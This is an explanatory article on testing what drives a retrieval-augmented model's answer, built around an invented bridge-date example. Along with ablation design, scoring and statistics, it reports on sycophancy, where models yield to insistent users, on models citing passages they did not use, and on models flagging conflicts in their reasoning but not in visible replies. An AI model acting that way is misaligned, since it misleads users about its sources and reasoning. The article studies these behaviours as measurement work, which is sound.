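# Finding what drives a retrieval-augmented language model's answer: retrieved documents, model memory, style instructions and user pressure

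## The four influences on an answer, and what it means for one to drive it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program fetches documents for a question and places them in a language model's input before the model answers. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) lists search, customer support and medical question answering among its uses. Without retrieval, a language model has only what it learned in training, which may be out of date or wrong. Retrieval gives the model another source of facts, but it also makes the cause of a wrong answer harder to identify. Cleaning up the document collection is the remedy if a bad document caused the error, but it won't help if the error came from the model's training or from a tendency to agree with an insistent user.

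### How a RAG system builds its input

The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system had two stores of knowledge. One was the weights of BART-large, a text-generating model with 400 million parameters; they called this the parametric memory. The other was an index of Wikipedia, which they had cut into 21 million chunks of 100 words. A retriever turned each question into a list of numbers, picked the few chunks whose own numbers matched it best, and joined each chunk to the question. BART then worked from the question and one chunk at a time, and the system added up the results:

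P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(chunk | question) × P(answer | question, chunk)

The sum runs over the retrieved chunks, each with a weight. These weights don't show how much each chunk contributed to the answer, because the last factor also depends on BART's training. That probability is high when the chunk contains the answer, but it can also be high when BART had already learned the answer in training.

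Lewis and colleagues found a case of this in a variant of their system that reweighted the documents at every word. As it wrote the book title "The Sun Also Rises", one document had a large weight at the word "Sun", and then the weights evened out. BART completed the title when they gave it only the opening "The Sun" and no documents, so a model can start a title from a document and finish it from memory.

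Later systems often skip the joint training. *When Not to Trust Language Models* describes a simple 2022 set-up that ran an off-the-shelf search over Wikipedia and combined the retrieved text with the question. Chat assistants add more to the input. OpenAI (2024) describes the input to its models as a list of messages, each with a role: platform, developer, user, assistant or tool. The developer's standing instructions are usually called the system prompt. The user's messages and the assistant's earlier replies form the conversation, and the developer chooses where to paste the retrieved passages. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets out a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply when there are several. The model receives the messages and passages as one long run of text and writes its reply a piece at a time, each piece depending on everything before it.

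### A bridge and two dates

In an invented example, a user asks an assistant when a certain bridge opened. The model would answer 1931 if its input contained no documents. The retriever has fetched a local history page that gives 1934, and the user has added, "I'm sure it was 1934." The system prompt requires one confident sentence. The assistant replies that the bridge opened in 1934.

| Influence | Where it enters | In the bridge case | Supplies a date? | Can a tester remove it? |
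|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved document | Passages in the input | A history page with 1934 | Yes | Yes |
| Model memory | The weights, through training | 1931 | Yes | No |
| User pressure | The user's messages | "I'm sure it was 1934" | Yes | Yes |
| Style instruction | Usually the system prompt | One confident sentence | No | Yes |

The retrieved context is the fetched passages as they appear in the input. The model's prior, also called parametric knowledge or memory, is the answer it gives from training alone. Here the retrieved context supports a different answer from the prior, which researchers call a knowledge conflict.

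User pressure is anything in the user's messages that pushes for or against an answer. In the bridge case, the user asserts an answer (1934) and expresses certainty ("I'm sure"), and either might change the model's answer. A user can also push without naming a date, by writing "Are you sure?" after a reply. Some shift towards the user's view is reasonable, since people know things about their local bridges. Sycophancy is shifting further than the support for that view warrants.

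The style instruction differs from the other influences because nothing in it suggests 1934 or any other year. It can still change the reply. If the assistant had been free to write a paragraph, it might have reported that its sources disagree and given both dates. Because it has to answer in one confident sentence, it must choose one of the dates from the other influences, and the instruction may affect which one it chooses.

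Instructions about sources differ from instructions about style. *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests three source instructions: use only the retrieved context, use the context first and memory as a fallback, or use memory first and the context when unsure. The right answer there changes with the instruction. A model told to use only the context should repeat a false statement from a relevant document, and should reply "I don't know" when the documents don't help. Anyone comparing the influence of documents and memory therefore has to keep the source instruction fixed, or they will be measuring how well the model follows it. The bridge assistant has no such instruction.

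### Why the answer alone does not reveal its source

An answer can match a retrieved document without having come from it. Lewis and colleagues found that on Natural Questions, a standard question set, their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer. A system that can only copy passages would have scored zero on these questions. The passages may have provided clues for some of the correct answers, but they cannot have supplied the wording.

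It is harder to tell which influence drove an answer when the document and the model's memory agree. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) studies four open models from the OLMo-3 and Qwen3 families. In its set-up, a model asked for France's capital answers "Paris" both when its document names Paris and when its document is about the capital of Canada. Yu and colleagues point out that agreement between document and memory is common in practice, because document collections often overlap with the text that models trained on.

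A wrong answer doesn't show what drove it any more than a correct one does. If the bridge opened in 1931, the assistant's reply is false, but the model may have followed the document, as its designers wanted. Researchers distinguish correctness, which is agreement with the facts, from faithfulness, which here means reliance on the source the model was supposed to use. If the model did follow the document, its reply is faithful despite being wrong. A model can also answer correctly from memory without using an inaccurate page in its input.

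Many RAG systems attach a citation to each claim, but a citation doesn't show that the cited passage produced the claim. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested this in *Cited but Unused* by replacing a value in the retrieved passages with a false one and running the question again. If a model kept the original value, they classed the claim as coming from memory. In the four models they tested above 1.5 billion parameters (three sizes of Qwen2.5, and Llama-3.1-8B), between 89% and 100% of these claims still carried a citation, about the same share as claims that followed the passages.

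### "Drives" as a comparison

An influence drives an answer if changing only that influence would have changed the answer. To find what drives an answer, a tester therefore needs at least one other answer to compare it with.

This is an old idea about causes in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) quotes the philosopher David Lewis: "We think of a cause as something that makes a difference", meaning a difference from what would have happened without it. Historians can only guess what would have happened, but a tester can edit a language model's input and run the model again. Researchers call this kind of test an ablation. They remove or change one part of the input, or of the model, to see how the answer changes.

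Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same input can produce 1934 on one run and 1931 on the next. A single changed answer may therefore be due to chance. David Lewis's definition of causal dependence for chancy events says that an effect depends on a cause if the chance of the effect would have been much lower without the cause. For the bridge, that means comparing how often the model answers 1934 across many runs with the history page and many runs without it.

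The comparison also needs a stated alternative. The encyclopedia gives the example of a woman who steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. The theft made her ill compared with leaving the shop empty-handed, but not compared with paying for the cake. "The document drove the answer" is incomplete in the same way. The alternative might be no document, the same page with a different year, or a page about a different bridge, and these can give different results.

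The answer also needs an alternative to be compared with. The style instruction may explain why the assistant wrote "1934" rather than a careful sentence with both dates, but it may not explain why the assistant wrote 1934 rather than 1931. Measuring only whether the reply changed doesn't distinguish these two effects.

### Necessary, sufficient and contributing influences

An influence is necessary for an answer if changing it alone changes the answer. Lawyers call this the but-for test, as in "the assistant would not have answered 1934 but for the history page." An influence is sufficient if the answer stays the same as long as that influence is present, however the others change. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) turns both definitions into tests for a classifier. The necessity test varies one input, holds the rest fixed, and counts how often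 the output changes. The sufficiency test holds that input fixed, varies all the others, and checks whether the output still changes.

In logic the two ideas are mirror images: if x is sufficient for y, then y is necessary for x. That doesn't carry over to causes. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* gives definitions as probabilities (2021) that make the difference plain. Put in terms of the bridge, they are:

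- **Necessity:** given that the document was present and the answer was 1934, the probability that the answer would not have been 1934 without the document.
- **Sufficiency:** given that the document was absent and the answer was something else, the probability that adding the document would have produced 1934.

The starting points differ, so a tester who has only removed documents from successful cases has learned about necessity and little about sufficiency.

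The bridge case is difficult because the document and the user both supply 1934. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes a forest fire with the same structure. Lightning strikes, an arsonist drops a match, and the forest burns. In one version the fire needs both the lightning and the match, while in the other either would have been enough.

Suppose the model changes its answer from 1931 to 1934 only when the page and the user both say 1934. Removing either one then brings back 1931, so each is necessary but not sufficient. Now suppose instead that either one alone would produce 1934. Removing just the page or just the user's remark then changes nothing, because the other is still there. A tester who ran only those two comparisons would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. This is called overdetermination, and the tester can detect it by removing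 both at once.

The existence of a backup seems a poor reason to say that the page had no part in the answer. Under Halpern's definition, when either lightning or a match would have been enough to start a fire, the two together are the cause and each is "part of a cause". Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, starts from a related intuition, that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. We can then say that the page contributes if it belongs to a group of influences that together produce 1934 and would not do so without the page. The page passes this test in both versions of the story. The style instruction might pass as well, if the model would otherwise have hedged, even though it could never produce 1934 by itself.

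In one more case, which removal cannot detect, two influences support the same answer but one takes priority. The encyclopedia describes a major and a sergeant who shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers advance because of the major, whom they obey over the sergeant. They would still advance if either order were removed. If the major shouted a different order, the soldiers would do something else, but changing the sergeant's order would have no effect. The equivalent test for the bridge is to change the year on the history page while the user still insists on 1934. If the answer changes with the page, the page took priority over the user.

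Even this test depends on which alterations count. If the sergeant had shouted a different order a little earlier, the soldiers would have obeyed it, so the sergeant has some influence. A similar problem arises with models. Abbas and colleagues found that how far they moved a date affected how often the models followed the altered date.

### Memory stays in every comparison

A tester can delete the history page, the user's remark and the style instruction, separately or together, but can't delete the model's memory in the same way because it isn't a passage in the input. The model needs the weights that produce 1931 to process the question and the page, so a tester can't remove its training and still have a model that works normally.

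As a result, testers can easily see what memory produces without the other influences, by asking the bare question to get the closed-book answer, but it is much harder to see what the other influences would produce without memory. If the history page turns out to be sufficient for 1934, that holds only against this model's memory of this bridge. A model with a stronger memory of 1931 might still answer 1931. Testers can ask about an invented bridge that no training text mentions, but that changes the question. They can also try to edit the fact in the weights, though Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, warns that such edits can alter knowledge beyond the intended fact.

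The model's memory can also hold conflicting answers, which Augenstein says arise when the training text contains contradictory versions of a fact. If both 1931 and 1934 appeared in the training text, the page may only have made the model more likely to give a date already in its memory.

The closed-book answer also shows only what memory can supply, which may be quite different from what memory does supply once documents are present. *In RAG We Trust?* reports an example from 2026 in which a model answered 83.7% of questions correctly with no documents, about six points better than with clean retrieved passages. When given three true but off-topic passages and told to answer only from the context, the same model declined to answer in all 147 cases. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the closed-book runs had no context and so needed a different instruction, but the model clearly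 had many of the answers in memory.

Abbas and colleagues saw something similar in a model that did not always abstain. For 220 claims, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages. When the researchers put a false value in the passages, the model followed the passages in 191 of the 220 cases.

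## Choosing what to measure and finding the model's answer without documents

An ablation compares answers, so a tester has to decide beforehand what counts as a difference between them. One measure can show a large effect where another shows none. A test of a document also needs an estimate of what the model would have answered without it, and answers vary from run to run with or without the document.

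### Measuring a change in the answer

The simplest method sorts replies by which source's answer they contain. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with passages that contradicted facts the models knew. It labelled each reply as containing only the answer from memory, only the document's answer, both, or neither. The context-following rate is the share of conflict cases in which the model gives the document's answer. A test that includes a user needs another label for the asserted answer, the specific answer in the user's message.

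These labels separate the influences only if each influence supports a different answer. In the bridge case, a reply of 1934 could reflect either the page or the user's remark. If a tester changes the remark to "I'm sure it was 1936" and leaves the rest alone, each influence supports a different year.

Labels miss smaller changes. A document can make 1934 much more likely without making it the most likely answer. If the tester can read the model's probabilities, the log-probability gap shows this:

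gap = log P(document's answer | input) − log P(memory's answer | input)

The gap is positive when the document's answer is the more likely of the two. It ignores every other answer, including "I don't know". A distance between answer distributions includes them all. One of the simplest is the total variation distance, which is 0 when two inputs produce the same spread of answers and 1 when the spreads don't overlap:

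distance = ½ × Σ |P(answer | input A) − P(answer | input B)|

The table applies both formulas to invented probabilities for the bridge, using natural logarithms and treating "anything else" as one answer.

| Input | P(1931) | P(1934) | P(anything else) | Gap | Distance from no documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 | −2.64 | 0 |
| History page with 1934 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | +0.69 | 0.55 |
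| Vague leaflet hinting at 1934 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.51 | 0.25 |
| Off-topic page | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | −1.39 | 0.50 |

The leaflet makes 1934 six times as likely, but 1931 is still the most common answer, so a tester who recorded only the most common answer would report no effect. The off-topic page's distance is nearly as large as the history page's, but it mostly made the model decline to answer and did not make 1934 more likely. The gap is misleading here too, since it rises by 1.25 only because 1931 became less likely. This is a good reason to report both probabilities alongside the gap.

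Labels work well for long replies and for commercial models whose probabilities the tester can't see. The gap works well for short answers from open models, especially when the effect may be too weak to change the top answer. The distance is useful for a change that doesn't name a particular answer, such as a new style instruction, but it doesn't show which way the answers moved.

### Why accuracy is a poor measure of reliance

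Accuracy measures whether an answer is correct, not how much the model relied on the documents. A model that always copied its answer from the documents would score 100% with true documents and 0% with false ones, though it relied on them completely in both cases.

*PRGB Benchmark* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by putting several values into the same document in turn and averaging the scores. The main experiments used three values per question. A model answering from memory would give the same answer each time, so it would fail most versions.

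Accuracy scores also don't distinguish a reply that repeats a false claim with a warning from one that repeats it without a warning, so a tester who cares about the warning has to record it separately. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, multiple-choice questions with a passage that supported a wrong option. Only about a third of the responses mentioned a conflict. Gemini and the two open models mentioned it more often in their reasoning than in the justification the user would see.

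### How scoring can mislead

The easiest way to label a reply is string matching, which means searching its text for each candidate answer. Suppose the assistant replies, "The page gives 1934, but the bridge opened in 1931." A program that looks only for 1934 would label the reply as giving the document's answer, even though the assistant rejected it. Under Lou and colleagues' rules, the reply counts as "both", which is better but still doesn't show that the assistant clearly chose 1931.

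They checked their string matching against a language-model judge, which labelled 100 outputs from each of four datasets without seeing the string-match results. On one dataset, string matching labelled 34% of outputs "both" and the judge labelled 30%. On another, the figures were 1% and 8%. These totals are fairly close, but they don't show whether the two methods gave each output the same label, since errors in opposite directions cancel out.

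String matching can also miss correct answers, such as when the expected answer is "6" and the model writes "six". In *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024), a judge marked 88.4% of one Llama-3-8B model's answers correct, while string matching marked 69.1% correct.

Model judges can grade answers wrongly when the reference is false. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) asked thirteen models whether an answer matched a reference, after replacing some references with wrong ones. On a set of science questions with random replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The judges did worst when the answer and the reference both contained the replacement. They rejected these matching answers, apparently because the reference conflicted with what they had learned in training.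 A knowledge-conflict test often puts its judge in this position, since the document's answer is often false. Asking the judge which year the reply gives is probably safer than asking whether the reply is correct.

People should check a sample in any case. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026), four annotators labeled 48 replies, and the judge agreed with their majority about as well as they agreed with each other.

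Dropping the "neither" replies can distort the results even if every label is right. Suppose that out of 100 replies, 40 give the document's answer, 20 give the answer from memory and 40 give neither. The context-following rate is 40% of all replies, but 67% if the tester discards the "neither" group. If a new instruction makes the model more cautious and the counts become 30, 10 and 60, the rate falls to 30% of all replies but rises to 75% with the "neither" group discarded.

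A drop in the number of valid outputs may explain much of the increase in one published result. When Lou and colleagues adjusted a Llama model's internal activations to favour the context, its rate of document answers on one dataset rose from 27.3% to 43.8%. But the number of valid outputs listed beside those rates fell from 1,047 to 706. If the rates are shares of the valid outputs, the number of document answers rose only from about 286 to about 309.

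The answer format also affects the measurement. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, scored 31 open models both by searching a short written answer for the two candidate answers and by checking which candidate the model gave the higher probability. The two methods agreed closely on how often models gave the answer from memory (a correlation of about 0.98) but less well on how often they gave the document's answer (about 0.73), mainly because models writing freely sometimes gave a third answer, which the second method excludes.

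Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, compared free replies, yes/no questions and lettered choices in commercial models. When a user stated the opposite opinion, the models ranked similarly across formats by how far their answers moved, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.93. When a user disputed the answer without offering another, the rankings agreed less, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.63. Pressure also tended to push yes/no replies towards "no", whether the question was "was the action wrong?" or "was the action acceptable?", even though "no" means opposite things in the two cases. Testers who want to know how a deployed assistant behaves should therefore test it in the format it will use.

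### Estimating the prior

A model may answer the same question differently each time, so the tester has to ask it many times without documents to estimate how much the answers vary. *When to Trust Context* (2025) describes sampling 32 answers per question at a temperature of 0.5 (temperature controls how random the model's word choice is). A fact counted as "highly known" if at least 85% of the answers were correct, and as "maybe known" if between 30% and 85% were.

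Agreement among a few samples is weak evidence of a firm prior. If all n samples agree, the chance of a different answer on the next run could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. That limit is 45% for five samples and 13% for the 21 samples that Huang and Zhang took of each moral question.

The wording of the question needs to vary too. Lou and colleagues kept a fact only if the model got it right on the original question and on four paraphrases. When Fouilhé and colleagues put a false capital city in the prompt, Qwen3-14B answered from memory in 0% of cases if the prompt ended in a plain question-and-answer form, and in 95% if it ended with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name. The closed-book runs and the runs with documents therefore need the same wordings, or the comparison will mix the effect of the document with that of the phrasing.

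Testers measure the strength of a prior in several ways. Consistency is the share of samples that give the same answer, and it works with any model. For short answers from open models, the tester can read the answer's probability directly. Huang and Zhang convert consistency into a measure of how close the model is to being undecided between two answers:

u = 1 − |2p − 1|

Here p is the share of samples with one of the answers. If the model outputs 1931 in 14 of 20 runs and 1934 in the other six, p is 0.7 and u is 0.6. The value of u ranges from 0, when all runs agree, to 1, when they split evenly.

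The fact's popularity, based on page views or on how often a name appears in text, is an easier but less direct measure. Fouilhé and colleagues found that 17 of their 31 models answered from memory rather than the supplied text more often for frequently mentioned countries, but the largest, Qwen3-32B, showed no such link. Popularity also becomes less reliable over time. Tan and colleagues point out that newer models may have learned facts that were obscure when the benchmark was written.

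Measuring a model's closed-book prior requires a separate run without the document. If the model is given the document and asked what it knows independently, the document can still affect anything it writes. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports on replies that state the context's answer and the model's own knowledge separately. When the context was wrong and the reply flagged a conflict, the statement of the model's own knowledge included a right answer 63.6% of the time for a Qwen model and 43.8% for a Llama model. In the remaining cases, the model may never have known the answer, or the document may have changed what it wrote. Only a closed-book run on the same questions could distinguish these explanations.

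Asking the closed-book question first and then adding the document to the same conversation causes a related problem. The model's first reply becomes part of its input, and Huang and Zhang found that models generally stick to an earlier answer more often than they would give that answer in a fresh draw. The closed-book question should therefore go in a separate conversation.

### Varying what the model remembers

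A tester can't remove the model's memory from a comparison, but can compare cases in which it is strong, weak or absent. The easiest way is to choose facts by their closed-book scores. Luo and colleagues kept only questions that each of their models answered correctly at least 80% of the time, which left 86 of the 150 they sampled. This ensures that the passages contradict something the models know. But the results then apply only to well-known facts, which may differ from obscure ones in other ways, such as how implausible a false version looks.

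Another way is to invent the facts. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took 100 Wikipedia introductions, wrote 12 questions for each, and made ten versions with invented people, places, numbers and dates. They used rules to keep the texts coherent, so that totals still added up and events stayed in order. All nine models they tested did significantly worse on the invented versions of reasoning questions whose answers had changed. When the models failed, they rarely gave the real answer, so most of these failures weren't cases of falling back on it. Familiar names seem to help a model work with a text even when it isn't recalling the answer. Using an invented bridge would therefore prevent the model from recalling 1931, but would also make the page harder for it to use.

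Changing only the year on a page about a real bridge avoids unfamiliar names but leaves the model's memory of the original year in place. This tests how the model handles a conflict between the page and its memory, while a page about an invented bridge tests how it answers when it has no memory of the subject.

The most direct method is to train a fact into one copy of a model and leave it out of another, then ask both the same question with the same page. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* shows that training can add facts that a Llama model later recalls without documents. Extra training may change other behaviour too, so the second copy should get a similar amount of training on unrelated facts.

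### Telling an effect from noise

Setting the temperature to 0 makes a model pick its most probable word at each step, which should make the output repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial services still return different replies to the same prompt. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server processes several users' requests together, and the size of this batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because the hardware rounds as it goes, a different order can change the last digits of a result. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), this can change the chosen word when the top two are nearly tied.

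Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the probabilities themselves in four open models. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably between identical runs, and those near 0 or 1 varied much less. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at temperature 0 gave different text about a quarter of the time for GPT-4o-mini and less than a tenth of the time for Llama-3.1-8B. Different text can still give the same answer, but a single run at temperature 0 is not enough to establish what the model's answer is.

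Temperature 0 can also hide real effects. If a model gives in to a user on 20% of runs, its most likely reply is still to keep its answer, so the measured rate at temperature 0 would be 0%. For this reason, Gupta and colleagues took 20 samples per question at a temperature of 0.7.

More runs help only up to a point. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an average score over n questions, each with K runs, into two parts:

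variance of the average = (variance between questions + variance within a question ÷ K) ÷ n

Running each question more times reduces only the variance within questions. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, going from one run to two cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Reducing it further requires more questions. A verdict on one particular bridge involves only one question, so the tester can reduce the variance only by adding runs.

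Pairing, which means running each question both with and without the document, reduces noise without adding runs. The tester subtracts one score from the other for each question and averages the differences. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of that average, is √(variance of the differences ÷ n), where n is the number of questions. Hard questions tend to be hard in both conditions, so subtraction removes much of that shared variation. If the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated effect.

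Replies to the same question aren't independent. With 100 questions, five wordings of each and 20 runs per wording, a tester has 10,000 replies, but they cover only 100 questions. Miller found that grouping related questions in the calculation made the standard error on one reading test about three times larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole questions. The program draws a new set of questions at random, allowing repeats, keeps every reply to each one, and recalculates the effect. Doing this thousands of times shows how much the effect would vary with a different set of questions.

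The same work includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. In a document experiment, the tester would collect two batches of answers from the same input and put them through the whole analysis. This is especially useful for the distance measure, which can't be negative and so will usually be above zero by chance alone.

Testing many influences, models and wordings produces false alarms. With 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level is 64%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model scores, applies Holm's correction across all the comparisons, including those the user might not have reported. Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the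 first failure. With p-values of 0.004, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20, the first two limits are 0.0125 and 0.0167. Only the 0.004 result is significant, because 0.02 is above the second limit.

A result that fails the test doesn't prove there is no effect. Gupta and colleagues called an effect absent only when a further test supported that conclusion, for example by showing that any effect was smaller than a limit they set in advance.

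### Keeping only the correct first answers

In many experiments, researchers ask a model questions, keep the cases it got right, and then challenge the model or add a false document. This selection produces changed answers even if the challenge or document has no effect.

For example, a tester might ask a model 200 questions. The model has a 90% chance of answering each of the first 100 correctly and a 50% chance for each of the other 100. On the first run it gets 90 and 50 right, so the tester keeps those 140 questions. When the tester then asks "Are you sure?", 48 of the 140 answers (34%) become wrong.

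Suppose the tester had asked those 140 questions again in new conversations, with no challenge. On average, the model would get 90% of the 90 right and 50% of the 50, or 81 + 25 = 106 answers. The other 34 answers, or 24%, would have changed to wrong ones by chance. Chance would therefore account for all but about ten points of the 34%.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The tester kept some questions only because the model got them right by chance, and it won't always do so on the next run. The reverse happens with the 60 questions that the model first got wrong. On a second run it would get 9 + 25 = 34 of them right, which might look like successful self-correction even though overall accuracy would still be 70%.

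New conversations aren't quite the right baseline for a challenge, since a challenged model can see its first answer and tends to keep it. Huang and Zhang's control keeps the first answer and the request to answer again, and deletes only the user's challenge:

effect of the challenge = share changed with the challenge − share changed without it

Even this comparison depends on which first answers the tester keeps. When Huang and Zhang started from the answer that each model gave less often, a user's opposing opinion raised the rate of switching to the model's usual answer by 33 to 77 percentage points in nine of ten models. The content of the user's line had little effect on the switching. They concluded that the models were mostly returning to their usual answers and deferring little to the user.

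In document tests, too, if a tester picks questions because the model answered them correctly without documents, those same answers will overstate how well it knows the material. The tester can avoid this by choosing questions with one batch of closed-book answers and using a new batch as the baseline.

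## Designing the comparisons: removal, replacement, controls and combinations

To find out whether the history page drove the answer of 1934, a tester could delete the page, replace it with an unrelated one, change the year on it, reword it or move it to another part of the input. Each edit tests something different.

### What each edit tests

| Edit | In the bridge case | Question it answers | Main complication |
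|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Take out the history page | Would the model answer 1934 without the page? | The input is also shorter and has no document |
| Replace | Put in a page about a canal, of equal length | Does this page's content matter, or would any page do? | An off-topic page can make the model decline to answer |
| Contradict | Change 1934 to 1937 on the page | Does the answer follow the year on the page? | The new year may be less believable |
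| Reword | Give the same facts in other sentences | Does the wording matter? | Rewording can change the emphasis |
| Move | Put the page after the user's remark | Does the position matter? | The other parts of the input change position too |

Deletion most closely matches a decision designers face about whether to fetch documents at all, but it can leave an input that no user would send. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) built prompts from four fields, one of which held a number, and blanked out fields to measure what each contributed. With the number blanked, the first sentence is just "The roulette wheel landed on", so the model is also reacting to a broken sentence. A RAG test has the same problem if the tester deletes the page but leaves an instruction to use the passage below.

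Replacing text with filler of equal length separates the effect of content from that of length. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, did this with the instructions for an agent, a model that works through a task in steps and can call tools such as a search. The test questions came from HotpotQA, where answers need facts from more than one article. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.198 (out of 1) with two real blocks of instructions and 0.031 with meaningless padding of the same length, so length didn't produce the benefit. The result is weaker evidence for Liu's other claim, that length doesn't explain why extra instructions sometimes lower the score, because the padded prompts apparently lacked the tool instructions, on which most of the score depends. A better test would keep the tool instructions and add padding to them.

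Changing the year on the page gives the clearest positive result. If the model's answer changes from 1934 to 1937 when the page does, and nothing else in the input mentions 1937, the page almost certainly supplied the year. If the answer stays at 1934, the result is harder to interpret, because the model might have taken 1934 from the original page but rejected 1937 as less plausible.

Rewording and moving mostly serve as checks on the other results. Liu's main finding, that tool instructions alone did better than all five blocks together, held in three wordings, with gaps of 3%, 20% and 13%. The rankings of six combinations were less consistent, with correlations of only 0.14 to 0.49 between wordings. In a smaller test of order, the best and worst arrangements of the same two blocks differed by 62%. A tester who uses only one wording and one order should therefore be cautious about small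 differences.

### Control edits

Each of these edits changes the wording as well as the factor under test, and models sometimes change their answers when only the wording changes. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) raise this as a general objection to counterfactual prompting in *Compared to What?*. Counterfactual prompting means changing one factor in a prompt and attributing any change in the output to that factor.

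Their argument starts from the fact that a factor can be worded in many ways. To change a patient's gender, a tester can swap the pronouns or state the gender outright, and each version also changes the prompt's vocabulary and grammar. Researchers on causation call such an edit a compound treatment because it changes the factor and the wording together. If different wordings have different effects, "the effect of the patient's gender" isn't a single quantity. A tester can specify the edit more narrowly, or try many wordings and check that the effect is stable. Yang and colleagues instead measure how much change the wording alone would produce.

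Researchers compare the edit they are testing with a control edit, a change of similar size and form that should not matter. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%, so the result of the gender swap is not by itself evidence of bias.

The control has to match the size of the edit. With Llama-3.1-8B, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads) altered 5% to 6% of answers to two triage questions, while paraphrases that changed 60% altered 13% to 14%. Yang and colleagues therefore have a model rewrite each prompt, in up to 50 attempts, until the share of changed tokens is within half a percentage point of the share in the target edit. A simpler control adds an irrelevant sentence at the start, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment."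 For each prompt they then calculate:

excess effect = distance(original, target edit) − distance(original, control edit)

The distance is between the model's answer probabilities before and after the edit. A statistical test checks whether the average excess is above zero.

They used this method to repeat an earlier study of 100 patient descriptions, which had reported that models were sensitive to gender and writing style. They ran 120 tests, covering four kinds of edit, three triage questions, five measures and two Llama models. After correction for the number of tests, five results were significant, all from adding colourful language in the smaller model. Repeatedly sampling the unchanged prompt would not have been an adequate control. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than random sampling did, but 12 of those 14 showed no more than paraphrasing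 did.

The method might find so little because it is too strict. To check, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and then asked "Is this patient male?", and the two models changed 87% and 96% of their answers. The method also detected a small bias in Qwen3-32B when it classified people as professors or nurses from their biographies. Swapping a biography to female multiplied the odds of "professor" by about 0.6, although the share of answers changed by the swaps was only 0.7 percentage points higher than the share changed by paraphrasing.

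A paraphrase may alter the meaning, which makes real effects harder to detect, so a null result means only that the tester could not distinguish the edit's effect from that of a paraphrase. The distance also doesn't capture the direction of a change, so Yang and colleagues use a regression when they have a direction to test. In the bridge case the direction is clear, and the tester can compare how often each edit produces the year in question.

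Each influence on the bridge answer needs its own control. If the tester changes the year on the page, the control could be a change to another number there, such as the bridge's length. The control for the user's remark could be a remark that expresses no view. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) uses two baselines for its 13 pressure lines: a neutral user line and no added line. Comparing the two baselines shows the effect of adding a user line that applies no pressure. The control for the style instruction could be an equally long instruction to use British spelling.

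Even a trivial addition to a prompt can matter. In *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) added a single underscore before arithmetic prompts. The underscore had no detectable effect on Mistral-7B, but it caused a small, statistically significant drop in GPT-OSS-20B's score for the right answer.

### A separate answer for each source

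If the tester changes the user's remark to "I'm sure it was 1937", each source supports a different year: 1931 from the model's memory, 1934 from the document and 1937 from the user. The tester can then tell which source a reply matches.

He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, built a test of this kind. Each question had a correct answer, a wrong answer for the user to assert and a different wrong answer for a passage to support. They tested the user's claim and the passage separately and together, keeping only questions that the model had answered correctly without either, which left 182 for Qwen3.5-9B. With only the passage, the model gave the passage's answer to 57.1% of these questions. When the user also asserted the other wrong answer, the model gave the passage's answer to 44.0%, the user's answer to 22.5%, and either its original answer or some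 other one to the rest.

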